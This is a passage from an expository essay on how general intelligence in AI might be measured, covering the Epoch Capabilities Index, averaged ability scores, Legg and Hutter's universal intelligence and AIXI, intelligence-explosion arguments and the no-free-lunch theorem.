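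Nobody knows the slopes beforehand, so Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, looking for values that make the observed scores likely. It first rescales multiple-choice benchmarks so that random guessing earns zero, and it leaves out any model with fewer than four scores between 10% and 90%. The estimation uses only benchmark scores, not a model's size, maker or release date. Finally, Epoch sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from 2025, scores 150.

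On this scale, Epoch AI scores the March 2023 version of GPT-4 at 126 and Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, at 162. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Epoch AI reported in *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026* that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 174, which was above the trend and beat GPT-6 Astra's previous record of 169. A week later, the blogger Zvi reported in *AI #195* that OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra had matched that score.

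Small differences on the index mean little. In July 2026, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reported Epoch's scores as 161 for Fable 5 and 159 for Opus 5, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ahead of both. Epoch's later scores are 162.5 for Fable 5, 161.6 for Opus 5 and 161.1 for Sol, putting Sol last. Epoch recalculates every score when new results come in, and its margins of error for these models are about three points either way.

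Epoch AI compares the index to an IQ test and says its scale is arbitrary and has no maximum. A ten-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but its practical effect depends on the benchmark. The 24-point difference between GPT-5 and Fable 5.2 multiplies the odds of success by about 7 on a benchmark with WeirdML's slope and by about 150 on one with ARC-AGI's.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, proposes using it to detect a sudden acceleration in AI capabilities, such as one that automated AI research might cause. The index's arbitrary zero does not matter for this purpose, because a change in the rate of progress would still be visible.

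A more serious limitation is that the formula assumes a general factor. All the slopes are positive, so a model with a higher capability should do better on every benchmark. This works tolerably for comparing models with one another but fails for comparing models with people, which the singularity argument requires. Most people do almost perfectly on the puzzles of ARC-AGI and little better than chance on GPQA Diamond, while many models have shown the opposite pattern. If a person and a model each get a single capability number, the formula cannot predict that the person will do better on one benchmark and the model on the other.

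### One ability, or many trained together

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that the single number predicts a model's scores well, which it would not do if the benchmarks had little in common. A principal component analysis of the same data also gave one large component with positive weights, though it accounted for only about half of the variance, compared with Krakauer's 90%. Epoch used many more benchmarks, all from 2023 or later. It filled in missing scores from those of similar models, which probably made the data look a little tidier than they are.

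The second component was only borderline significant. It gave positive weight to benchmarks that require a model to act on its own, such as by operating a computer, and negative weight to benchmarks of vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Epoch named the component "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on models that write software on their own, which apparently hadn't made them exceptional at mathematics.

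The large first component has two possible explanations. In what Epoch calls the "deep" world, a single ability underlies performance on tasks that look unrelated, so developers who improve it improve everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and developers have to work on each one, which they do because their customers want models that can do everything. Benchmark scores look roughly the same in both worlds.

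Thomson and Spearman disagreed about people in much the same way, but AI models have builders who choose what to improve. Epoch thinks Claudiness is slight evidence for the contingent world. It thinks the large sums developers spend on training data for particular industries are better evidence, although training on one industry's tasks could still help with others.

Correlations between kinds of benchmark don't settle whether AI systems have a general factor. Epoch AI found median correlations of roughly 0.7 to 0.8 both within and across categories, and a median of 0.90 between single benchmarks and the index. These figures seem to support a general factor, but the index is made from the same benchmarks, and Epoch AI warns that models released years apart differ on almost any task. Benchmarks can therefore correlate highly over several years even when today's models have different strengths.

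Epoch suggests finding an unusual benchmark that developers haven't trained for and checking whether scores on it follow the general dimension. Robot control might qualify. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Fable 5.2 has become much better at controlling robots, even on tasks nobody explicitly trained it to do. On RoboDojo, a benchmark with a simulated two-armed robot, it scored 64.9%, against 27.6% for its predecessor Fable 5.1 and 29.8% for GPT-6 Astra.

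When a language model outperforms most systems built for robots, that is good evidence that abilities can transfer. But Fable 5.2 is only five points ahead of GPT-6 Astra on the ECI. Even on ARC-AGI, where scores rise steeply with the ECI, a five-point lead would correspond to at most 26 percentage points, and Fable leads by 35 on RoboDojo. Either RoboDojo scores rise even more steeply or something besides general capability helped Fable, and outsiders don't know enough about its training to tell which.

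If the general factor is contingent rather than deep, an intelligence explosion would be slower but still possible. Epoch doubts that there is any limit in principle to training models on everything, and expects broad improvement to continue for as long as developers can pay for it.

### Averaging ten abilities

Researchers can also decide in advance which abilities make up general intelligence, instead of extracting a factor from whatever scores are available. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks and colleagues defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They based their measure on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which grew out of John Carroll's hierarchy of human abilities and underlies most modern IQ tests.

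"A Definition of AGI" scores AI models out of 100 on each of ten broad abilities: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing, and speed. A model's AGI score is the simple average of the ten. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 58%.

An average lets strengths make up for weaknesses. GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories, 30 for speed and 40 for vision, but reached 58% overall because the first five abilities on the list averaged 82. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that a system with no long-term memory isn't general, however good it is at mathematics. Abilities depend on one another, and a missing one may hold back all the others.

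Fourati replaces the average with a family of averages that penalise unevenness to different degrees. For *n* abilities with scores *s*ᵢ, the general formula is

AGI*ₚ* = ((*s*₁*ᵖ* + … + *sₙᵖ*)/*n*)^(1/*p*).

With *p* = 1 this is the ordinary average. As *p* approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, which for two scores is the square root of their product. Lower values of *p* give still more weight to the lowest scores, so the choice of *p* can change which system ranks higher. Suppose one system scores 90 and 10 on two abilities and another scores 45 on both. The uneven system leads by 50 to 45 on the ordinary average but trails by 30 to 45 on the geometric mean, and its score falls to 18 at *p* = −1.

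Fourati averages the results over every *p* from −1 to 1, which lowers GPT-4's score from 27% to 7% and GPT-5's from 58% to 24%. Fourati argues that these lower figures are more realistic because GPT-5 was scoring between about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2 at the time. Later models have scored 90% and above on ARC-AGI-2, which weakens this argument. ARC-AGI-2 tests abstract reasoning, and a model could master it while still scoring zero on long-term memory.

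The new measure is also very severe. A system with perfect scores on nine abilities and zero on the tenth would score 90% on Hendrycks and colleagues' measure but only about 38% on Fourati's. Epilepsy surgery in 1953 left Henry Molaison almost unable to form new long-term memories, yet his IQ afterwards was above average. He needed care for the rest of his life, but few people would say he had lost most of his general intelligence.

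A geometric mean is zero if any score in it is zero, so Fourati replaces every zero with 10⁻⁶, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. Replacing zeros with 10⁻³, which is also tiny, would double the result to 32%. Fourati's criticism of plain averages still holds, because ignoring a complete failure is also a choice. But nothing in the data determines how much a weakness should count.

### Strange intelligence

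Some philosophers conclude that no weighting is correct. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) argues against picturing AI progress as a line from narrow systems, through human-level general intelligence, to superintelligence.

They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. It is more general the wider the range of both. There are enormously many goals and environments, and there is no neutral way to sort them into types or decide how much each type should count. One formula might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, while an equally plausible one gives a very different number. Fourati's *p* is a small example, since each value of it yields a different formula.

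Using human abilities as the standard would settle the weights, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel think it arbitrary to favour what one species is good at. People can't work out a hundred digits of pi in their heads, sense electric fields in water, or remember most of what they read. It is also unclear why human abilities as different as seeing a cluttered room correctly and solving verbal puzzles should be part of one quantity.

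Chilson and Schwitzgebel call minds that resemble ours "familiar intelligence" and expect AI to remain "strange intelligence", superhuman at some things and subhuman at others, with occasional mistakes that hardly any person would make. They think a system that confuses a strawberry with a toy poodle may still have general intelligence, just as people have it despite being fooled by optical illusions. They also think a system may score high on an IQ test without having general intelligence.

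The strong correlations between benchmarks are the best reply to this. Chilson and Schwitzgebel themselves say that a single scale loses a lot of information to the extent that abilities correlate weakly. Among AI models, abilities mostly correlate strongly. Benchmarks are a small sample of possible tasks, which people chose because they care about them and which developers then trained for. But the scale would still be useful for the tasks people care about, as Chalmers said in reply to Dennett.

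The 2026 results partly match what Chilson and Schwitzgebel would predict. In Journal du Net's comparison, GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 on five of nine benchmarks and trailed on four. Astra was 12 points ahead on scientific computing tasks and about 8 points behind on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. With two models this close, which one is more intelligent depends on how much weight each benchmark gets.

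Models differ much more in how often they guess. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often a model guesses when it can't answer a factual question correctly, instead of admitting that it doesn't know. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) gives a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*, published a month earlier, gives 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The models ran at different effort settings, but that is unlikely to explain such a wide gap between models that all rank near the top overall.

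More knowledge doesn't seem to make a model guess less. The Decoder reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 7 points higher on the test overall than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, but its guessing rate also rose by 14 points to 50%. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* similarly reports that Fable 5 ranked first on the test with a middling guessing rate of 55%.

However, guessing may be partly a habit rather than a lack of ability. A student who answers every question may still know which answers are uncertain, and a developer can train a model to answer more or less readily. These figures are therefore better evidence that AI models have uneven profiles than that they have uneven intelligence.

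Reports conflict on whether the best systems still fail at obvious things. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, from November 2026, calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, defining AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. It still finds areas where the model falls well behind people, but these gaps are harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors. Zvi's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* describes something closer to strange intelligence, in which GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great trouble working out what its user wanted.

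Other results look more like a single ranking. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 dominates new industry benchmarks at a steep premium* reported in July 2026 that Fable 5 ranked first on all eight of Artificial Analysis's indices for particular kinds of work, including law, medicine, finance and engineering, so any weighting of the eight would put it first. The order of the models below it varied by field. Comparisons over time can also be made without agreeing on weights when the gap is large enough. A leading model of 2026 is more capable than GPT-4 because it beats GPT-4 at nearly everything.

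Chilson and Schwitzgebel think machines are unlikely ever to have that kind of lead over people. They expect people to keep some strengths that AI lacks as long as its basic design differs from ours, even when it is extremely good at the tasks that professors and graduate students take pride in. This is a forecast that their argument about weights doesn't establish. A machine with such a lead would be ultraintelligent in Good's sense, however strange its mind was.

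## Intelligence as average success over every computable task

Chilson and Schwitzgebel see no neutral way to weight the countless goals and environments in which a system might use its intelligence. Legg and Hutter (2007) made the most exact attempt to find one in *Universal Intelligence*. They collected informal definitions from psychologists and AI researchers and condensed them into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then expressed this definition mathematically. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) describes the result as one of the definitions closest to general acceptance for both people and machines.

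### The formula

An agent is anything that acts, and an environment is whatever it acts on. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, the agent responds with an action, and the cycle repeats. Legg and Hutter give the example of a game in which a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. The guess is the action, the way the coins land is the observation, and the money is the reward. With fair coins the best guess is always one head, but if the coins were biased, an intelligent player would eventually notice and change the guess.

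Rewards take the place of instructions, because a tester can't explain a task to every kind of agent. People train dogs with treats for the same reason. To keep the totals finite, Legg and Hutter allow only environments whose rewards never add up to more than 1. An agent's score is then

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) *V*(*π*, *μ*).

Here *π* is the agent, *μ* is an environment, and *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward, between 0 and 1, that the agent can expect in that environment. The sum covers every computable environment, meaning that a program could calculate the probability of each response. *K*(*μ*) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it, while the results of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly have no description much shorter than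 the full list. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, 2^(−*K*(*μ*)), so success at a simple task counts for more than success at a complicated one.

Some weighting of this kind is unavoidable, since nobody can average evenly over infinitely many environments. This is also why Legg and Hutter think the no-free-lunch theorem, which concerns an even average over all problems, doesn't apply to their score. They favoured simplicity because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. On an intelligence test, the expected next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10. But the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 when *k* runs from 1 to 4, and its next value is 58. We think 10 is the intelligent answer because the rule behind it is simpler.

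*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to performance in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The number sequence shows that people treat a preference for simplicity as part of intelligence, but not that a task should count for exactly half as much with every extra bit.

Legg and Hutter checked that the formula ranks some basic agents sensibly. An agent that acts at random scores low. An agent scores higher if it keeps a table of which actions were rewarded after which observations, because it can exploit simple regularities. But it can't learn to alternate between two actions, since it doesn't remember its own last action, and it can't plan. Suppose it is at the bottom of a playground slide, where resting earns a small reward, climbing earns nothing and sliding down earns sixteen times as much as resting.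 It will hardly ever climb. An agent that remembers more and looks two steps ahead does better in both cases and has a higher score.

Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, scores below even the agent with the table because it can only play chess, which is just one environment and a fairly complicated one. Legg and Hutter wouldn't guess at a human's score, but they thought people might not score much higher than some learning programs, because much of the brain is specialised for processing information from human senses.

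### A small example with a ceiling

Suppose only three environments exist, A, B and C, with complexities of 1, 2 and 3 bits and therefore weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. In each, the agent presses a left or a right button twice, and every correct press earns a reward of ½. Left is always correct in A, right is always correct in B, and in C left is correct the first time and right the second. The agent doesn't know which environment it is in.

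| Agent | Reward in A | Reward in B | Reward in C | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always presses left | 1 | 0 | ½ | 0.5625 |
| Always presses right | 0 | 1 | ½ | 0.3125 |
| Tosses a coin | ½ | ½ | ½ | 0.4375 |
| Presses left, then switches only if that didn't pay | 1 | ½ | ½ | 0.6875 |

The last agent learns from its first press, and no agent that starts without knowing its environment can score higher. An agent that knew which environment it was in would score 0.875. The others fall short because a first press that earns a reward in A and C fails in B, and after a rewarded first press the agent still can't tell A from C.

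The maximum score is 0.6875, so no agent can be twice as intelligent as one that scores more than half of that, or about 0.344, and even the coin-tosser scores higher than 0.344.

The full score has a ceiling for similar reasons. The weights add up to at most 1, no environment gives a total reward above 1, and one computable environment never gives any reward, so every score is below 1. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, note that one can choose the weights so that an agent acting at random scores exactly ½. No agent could then score twice as high as a random one, though some would be far more useful. So ratios of this score don't match what people mean by "twice as intelligent", and the score is better suited to ranking agents.

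### How AIXI works

The best agent in the table is a miniature version of AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter had already described in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence* (2000). Legg and Hutter built their score from the theory of AIXI, and AIXI gets the highest possible score by definition.

AIXI starts with a hypothesis for every computable environment it could be in. It gives each hypothesis a starting probability proportional to that environment's weight in the formula, so simpler environments start out more likely. In the example above, which has only three environments, the starting probabilities are 57% for A, 29% for B and 14% for C.

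After every observation, AIXI updates these probabilities by Bayes's rule, which raises the probability of hypotheses that predicted the observation and lowers the rest. If the first press of the left button gives a reward, B is impossible and the probabilities become 80% for A and 20% for C.

To choose an action, AIXI considers every possible course of future actions and responses, weighs each by its probability, and picks the action with the highest expected total reward. In the example, pressing left first is best because it has a 71% chance of producing a reward, and if it fails, the agent knows that it is in B. AIXI therefore needs no separate drive to explore, because it already tries something unfamiliar when the information is likely to bring more reward than the agent gives up to get it.

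AIXI is optimal only on the weighted average, and it doesn't beat every agent in every environment. In B, an agent that always presses right earns twice as much as the learner.

### A continuum with a known endpoint

Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, base their continuum of intelligence on this score, with AIXI as the endpoint. They say they don't use the score literally, and they don't assign a score to any system. The score lets them describe superintelligence as far higher on the continuum than human-level AI without setting an exact threshold for either.

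They also warn against comparing AIXI with a trained language model. AIXI is a method of learning, so its counterpart is the model's design and training process. A specialised system may do better than AIXI on particular benchmarks, but AIXI eventually does better as the tasks become broader, if it has learned from the same data.

No computer can run AIXI, but some algorithms get closer to it as they get more computing power. Genewein and colleagues take this to suggest that intelligence, in this sense, can keep improving with more computing power and data, given the right algorithms. But they acknowledge that brute-force versions would need "very rapidly growing compute resources" for linear gains.

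A bounded version of AIXI that Hutter described in 2000 does at least as well as any other agent limited to programs of *l* bits and *t* steps of computing, but its computing time is about *t* × 2*ˡ*. Every ten extra bits make it about a thousand times slower. With programs of 1,000 bits, the equivalent of 125 characters of text, the factor 2*ˡ* is about 10³⁰¹. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the gains from better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. Even if all of that growth went into running this agent, the limit on program length could rise by only about 3.3 bits a year.

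Real AI systems improve much faster than that because they don't search by brute force. Genewein and colleagues suggest that training a large model to predict text from the internet roughly approximates the part of AIXI that makes predictions, and that software that lets the model plan and act supplies some of the rest. If so, current methods might face no fundamental barrier to superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues call these arguments "neither complete nor conclusive", which seems fair, because a method can resemble AIXI in outline and still stop improving long before it approaches AIXI's score.

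### Whether intelligence can explode

*Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) applied the theory to the singularity. Chalmers had argued that an intelligence explosion was possible but had said little about what intelligence is, and Hutter wanted to know what exactly would explode.

Hutter imagined a society of software people, whom he called insiders, living in a virtual world while biological humans watch from outside. If extra computing power speeds up the insiders and their surroundings equally, the only change the insiders notice is that the outside world seems to slow down. If the power is used to create more insiders instead, each is as intelligent as before. The society as a whole might become more intelligent, as an ant colony seems more intelligent than an ant, but he saw no guarantee of this.

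The outsiders would see the virtual world speed up until they could no longer follow it. They could record it and play it back slowly for a while, but would fall further behind. An advanced society would also have good reasons to compress its information, and perfectly compressed information looks like random noise. So computing power could grow enormously without anyone, inside or outside, observing an intelligence explosion.

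Speed matters when the agent and its surroundings speed up by different amounts. A faster agent has more time to think about each observation, while a faster environment gives it more information for each decision. Hutter expected both to improve decisions, probably up to some limit. Speed and intelligence are therefore harder to separate than Chalmers's treatment suggests. For example, a chess program plays better on a faster computer because it can look further ahead.

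Hutter then asked whether intelligence has an upper bound. In a world that consists only of noughts and crosses, it does, because perfect play is easy to find and more computing power can't improve on it. Chess also has a perfect strategy, but finding it would take so much computing that players can keep getting better without ever reaching it. Hutter thought there might be enough matter in the universe to build a perfect chess player but probably not a perfect Go player.

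If the Legg-Hutter score is the right measure, performance in the real world has a ceiling, as it does in chess. The ceiling is AIXI, which no computer can reach, though Leike and Hutter proved that computers can get as close as we like. Their proof is slightly disappointing because it relies on later rewards counting for less in their version of the score. If each step counts half as much as the one before, everything after the first 20 steps makes up only about a millionth of the total. A program with a table of AIXI's choices for those 20 steps could then repeat one action forever and still score within about a millionth of AIXI. Such a table exists mathematically, but nobody knows how to produce it.

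Hutter doubted that people are already close to the ceiling, but said he couldn't rule it out. He expected room above us because humans are more intelligent than dogs, and dogs more intelligent than worms, not merely faster, and he saw no good argument that the series stops with us. This is a sensible extrapolation, but it doesn't depend on the formula.

A small difference in score may also have large effects. Hutter compared it to a race in which the winner takes everything by a fraction of a second. For example, under these weights, if describing chess takes 1,000 bits, an agent that plays chess perfectly and an otherwise identical agent that can't play at all differ in score by less than 10⁻³⁰⁰. The same is true of any other single task that takes as many bits to describe, however important it is to us.

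The ceiling therefore rules out unlimited growth in the Legg-Hutter score, though Hutter pointed out that one can rescale a bounded score into an unbounded one. It doesn't show whether machines far more capable than us are possible, since nobody knows the human score. Hutter thought much more intelligent machines were plausible but left open whether the result would count as an intelligence explosion.

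### The choice of reference machine

The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, or more precisely on the simple idealised computer that runs the programs, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine. They argued that the choice of machine usually makes little difference to complexity. Any such machine can run another's programs with a translator, so their measures of complexity differ by at most the length of the translator.

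However, each extra bit in an environment's description halves its weight in the score. A translator 100 bits long can therefore change an environment's weight by a factor of up to 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. In the example with three environments, suppose another reference machine describes C in one bit and A in three. The agent that always presses right now scores 0.5 and the one that always presses left scores 0.375, which reverses their ranking.

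Leike and Hutter showed that, on some reference machines, AIXI will stick to any routine that a program could follow, such as doing nothing, as long as it expects enough reward from it. They described an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the routine, but never gives any reward again once the agent departs from it. On these machines, the environment has such a short description that AIXI starts out almost certain that it is in it. If AIXI gives it a probability of 99%, departing from the routine can earn at most 1% of the possible reward on average, so AIXI follows the routine whenever it expects to earn more than that by doing so. It never finds out whether the punishment is real, because the environment looks normal to an agent that follows the routine.

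So every agent a computer could run, however stupid, scores almost the highest possible on some reference machine. Conversely, an AIXI that uses one reference machine can score close to the minimum on another. Leike and Hutter concluded that the score, which Hutter had helped to invent, is "entirely subjective".

Any ranking of agents across all computable environments comes from the weights. Without weights, we could call one agent more intelligent than another only if it did at least as well in every environment and better in some. Leike and Hutter proved that no agent beats another in this way, because some environment always gives the supposed loser a higher reward.

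The reference machines in these proofs are contrived. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that rankings can change with the machine, but they expected switching between simple machines to matter little for highly intelligent agents. This may well be true in practice, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine that would rule out the contrived ones. One attempt ranked machines by how easily they simulate one another, but Leike and Hutter report that it failed because the calculation does not converge. Requiring short translators doesn't help much either. In the 99% case, the contrived machine needs only about 7 extra bits to run an ordinary machine's programs, and the translator in the other direction can also be short if the routine is simple.

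Another remedy is to make AIXI explore more, so that it sometimes tests its beliefs. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its probability, and acts for a while as if it were true. But some kinds of exploration require the agent to do things that it knows are probably very damaging or dangerous. Exploration also changes only the agent, so the score still depends on the reference machine.

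### An agent outside its own world

AIXI considers only computable hypotheses, but AIXI itself isn't computable, so it can't consider the possibility that the world contains AIXI. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares it to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't suspect that the game is running the player's mind. A real machine is part of the world, and other things in it can damage, copy or upgrade the machine.

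Legg and Hutter's definition of an agent is awkward for a theory of the singularity, which is about machines that improve machines. They define an agent as a fixed rule that links every possible history to an action. A program that rewrites its own code as it learns still follows such a rule, so it has a single score that already reflects everything it will become. Self-improvement of this kind can't raise that score. A separate successor has its own score, which may be higher. The scale can therefore describe Good's chain of ever better machines, but not a single machine that becomes more intelligent.

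The most direct of several attempted repairs is to have AIXI predict its own actions the same way it predicts everything else. Wyeth and Hutter found that this version can fail to learn even a world in which the reward repeats the agent's last action. However, the failure requires a sequence of actions chosen to fool the agent, and the agent might never produce one. Adjusting its probabilities so that they add up to 1 fixes the problem in worlds without randomness.

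A more ambitious repair gives AIXI and its hypotheses access to a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that may themselves consult it. The agent is then no more powerful than the worlds it considers, and it can reason about others like itself. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of this approach but note that it still assumes unlimited computing power, which leaves it unclear how such an agent would treat recursive self-improvement. Genewein and colleagues say the framework in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* allows for agents that are part of their world and for worlds with several universal agents.

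These repairs matter more for AIXI than for the score, because a scale can be useful even if its endpoint is badly described. A thermometer would still work if physicists were wrong about the highest possible temperature.

### Tasks nobody cares about, on a scale nobody can calculate

No program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity for every string, so nobody can calculate the score exactly. Legg and Hutter answered that a definition doesn't have to be a test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no regularities at all, although in practice they can check for many regularities but not every possible one. Similarly, one could estimate an agent's score from a sample of environments. Legg and Veness took up this problem in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), though they said building a practical test was "not straightforward".

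AIXI is even less computable than this suggests. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) shows that no program can converge on AIXI's choices, even if it can revise its answers indefinitely. But a program can converge on the choices of an agent whose expected reward is arbitrarily close to AIXI's.

A more practical worry is that most computable tasks interest no one. A system could be very good at the tasks people care about and poor at the rest, or the reverse. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest counting only tasks of current or future human interest. Excluding all other tasks would invalidate many of AIXI's guarantees, so a gentler option is to give human tasks more weight, for example by choosing a reference machine on which they have short descriptions. This would also settle which machine to use, but it would make the measure human-centred, which Legg and Hutter wanted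 to avoid.

In *Artificiality's First Exam*, Hernández-Orallo (2026) used this approach to build a working test. Each question is a sequence to continue, such as "Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro". The reference machine is a small language model, and the "programs" are hints in plain English, such as "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy". A question's difficulty is the complexity of the simplest hint that lets the small model continue the sequence correctly.

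This measure has two parts, both in bits. The first reflects how low a probability the model assigns to the hint after processing the sequence. The second is the logarithm of the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) the model processes to reach the answer. Because it counts running time as well as length, the measure is a version of one by the computer scientist Leonid Levin, which is computable, unlike Kolmogorov complexity. Each extra bit doubles the search that someone might need to find the pattern, so ten extra bits make it about a thousand times longer.

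With the model Qwen3-14B as the reference machine, 51 questions passed all the checks. Hernández-Orallo gave them to twelve models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1. Harder questions got fewer correct answers, with a rank correlation of −0.79, and the models' estimated abilities correlated at 0.76 with the Epoch Capabilities Index. The test measures ability in bits, on a scale that starts at zero and has no maximum. GPT-5.6 Sol did best. Its estimated success rate fell to a third at a difficulty of 190 bits, and the hardest question was at 380 bits. A fairly weak model can therefore be used to set and grade questions that are too hard for much stronger ones.

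These results show that complexity can be used to measure intelligence in practice, despite the charge that nobody could do so. But they cover only sequences, mostly from English-language and Western culture, and are much narrower than the score Legg and Hutter defined. They also depend on the choice of reference machine. When ability is measured by the difficulty at which a model's success rate falls to a third, GPT-5.6 Sol is 2.0 times as able as Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite with Qwen3-14B as the reference machine, but only 1.4 times as able with Phi-4, another small model. Claude Haiku 4.5 ranks above Flash-Lite with Qwen3-14B and below it with Phi-4. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since only 38 questions passed the checks with Phi-4.

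## Whether anything can be good at every task

Each proposed measure of general intelligence needs someone to decide which tasks count and by how much. Some critics go further and argue that nothing can be good at every task, so "general intelligence" is a contradiction in terms. The AI researcher François Chollet, who devised the ARC-AGI puzzles, argued in his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion" that the no-free-lunch theorem proves there is no such thing as general intelligence.

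### The no-free-lunch theorem

According to the "no free lunch" theorem, no search or learning method does better than any other when we average performance evenly over all possible problems. David Wolpert and William Macready published the best-known version, for search, in 1997.

A small case shows why it is true. If a function assigns yes or no to each of three points in a row, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible functions. A searcher who doesn't know the function checks one point at a time and stops at the first yes or when no points are left.

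| Left | Middle | Right | Checks, left to right | Checks, right to left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 1 | 1 |
| yes | yes | no | 1 | 2 |
| yes | no | yes | 1 | 1 |
| yes | no | no | 1 | 3 |
| no | yes | yes | 2 | 1 |
| no | yes | no | 2 | 2 |
| no | no | yes | 3 | 1 |
| no | no | no | 3 | 3 |

Both orders take 14 checks in total, an average of 1.75 per function, and so do the other four orders. If the left point is a no, four functions remain. Two have a yes in the middle and two have a yes on the right, so neither point is more likely to be a yes. The remaining functions always split evenly on the next point, however many points the searcher has already checked.

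Prediction works the same way. Someone who sees the first two answers and guesses the third will be right for exactly four of the eight functions, whatever rule they use. Wolpert proved more generally that every learner gets 50% of unseen cases right when averaged over all yes-or-no problems, as *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) explains.

### Why the even average matters

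Giving all eight functions equal weight amounts to deciding every answer by a fair coin toss. Nothing can be learned in that case, because past answers give no information about later ones.

Now suppose that neighbouring points agree 90% of the time. Someone who guesses that the third answer will match the second is right 90% of the time, and someone who always guesses the opposite is right 10% of the time. The order of a search matters too. After a no on the left, the middle point has a 10% chance of being a yes and the right-hand point has an 18% chance, so someone looking for a yes should check the right-hand point next. The eight functions are the same as before, but some methods now do better than others.

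When the lists of answers are longer, almost all of the lists in the even average are noise. Fewer than one in a thousand strings of bits has a description more than ten bits shorter than the string. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls it "absurd" to assume that random data are as likely as structured data in the real world, and notes that if they were, learning of any kind would be futile.

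One response to the no-free-lunch theorem is to give simple patterns more weight, as the Legg-Hutter score does. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) proves that some learning methods then do better than others on average, and that this doesn't require favouring one kind of structure over another. However, the methods with the best guarantees are computable only in the limit, so a program can approach their answers, but there is no general way to tell when it has reached them. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* argues, more practically, that the problems people care about have a lot of structure in common, and that neural networks are already biased towards that structure.

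So a learner has to make assumptions that suit its world. This would still be bad news for general intelligence if broad assumptions were much worse than narrow ones, but they needn't be. Yudkowsky showed this with coin tosses in his answer to Chollet, MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded.)

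One of his predictors is a specialist that always gives heads a probability of 73%. Another, Laplace's rule of succession, learns from earlier flips. After *M* heads and *N* tails, it gives heads a probability of (*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2), so after four heads and no tails it gives tails a probability of 1/6.

If 100 tosses produce 73 heads, the specialist does better, giving the observed sequence about 9 times the probability that Laplace's rule does. If they produce 7 heads, Laplace's rule gives the sequence more than 10⁴¹ times the probability that the specialist does. The more general rule gives up very little even with 50 heads, when it gives the sequence about one eighth of the probability that predicting 50% every time does.

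Yudkowsky used such examples to rank predictors by generality. People are more general than Laplace's rule because they notice when heads and tails alternate, while the rule settles near 50%. Solomonoff induction, the uncomputable prediction method that AIXI uses, ranks above people because it considers every computable pattern. The ranking is a good answer to the claim that "more general" has no meaning. But these predictors are easy to rank only because each can handle nearly everything the one below it can, and people and language models aren't related in that way.

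### LeCun against Hassabis

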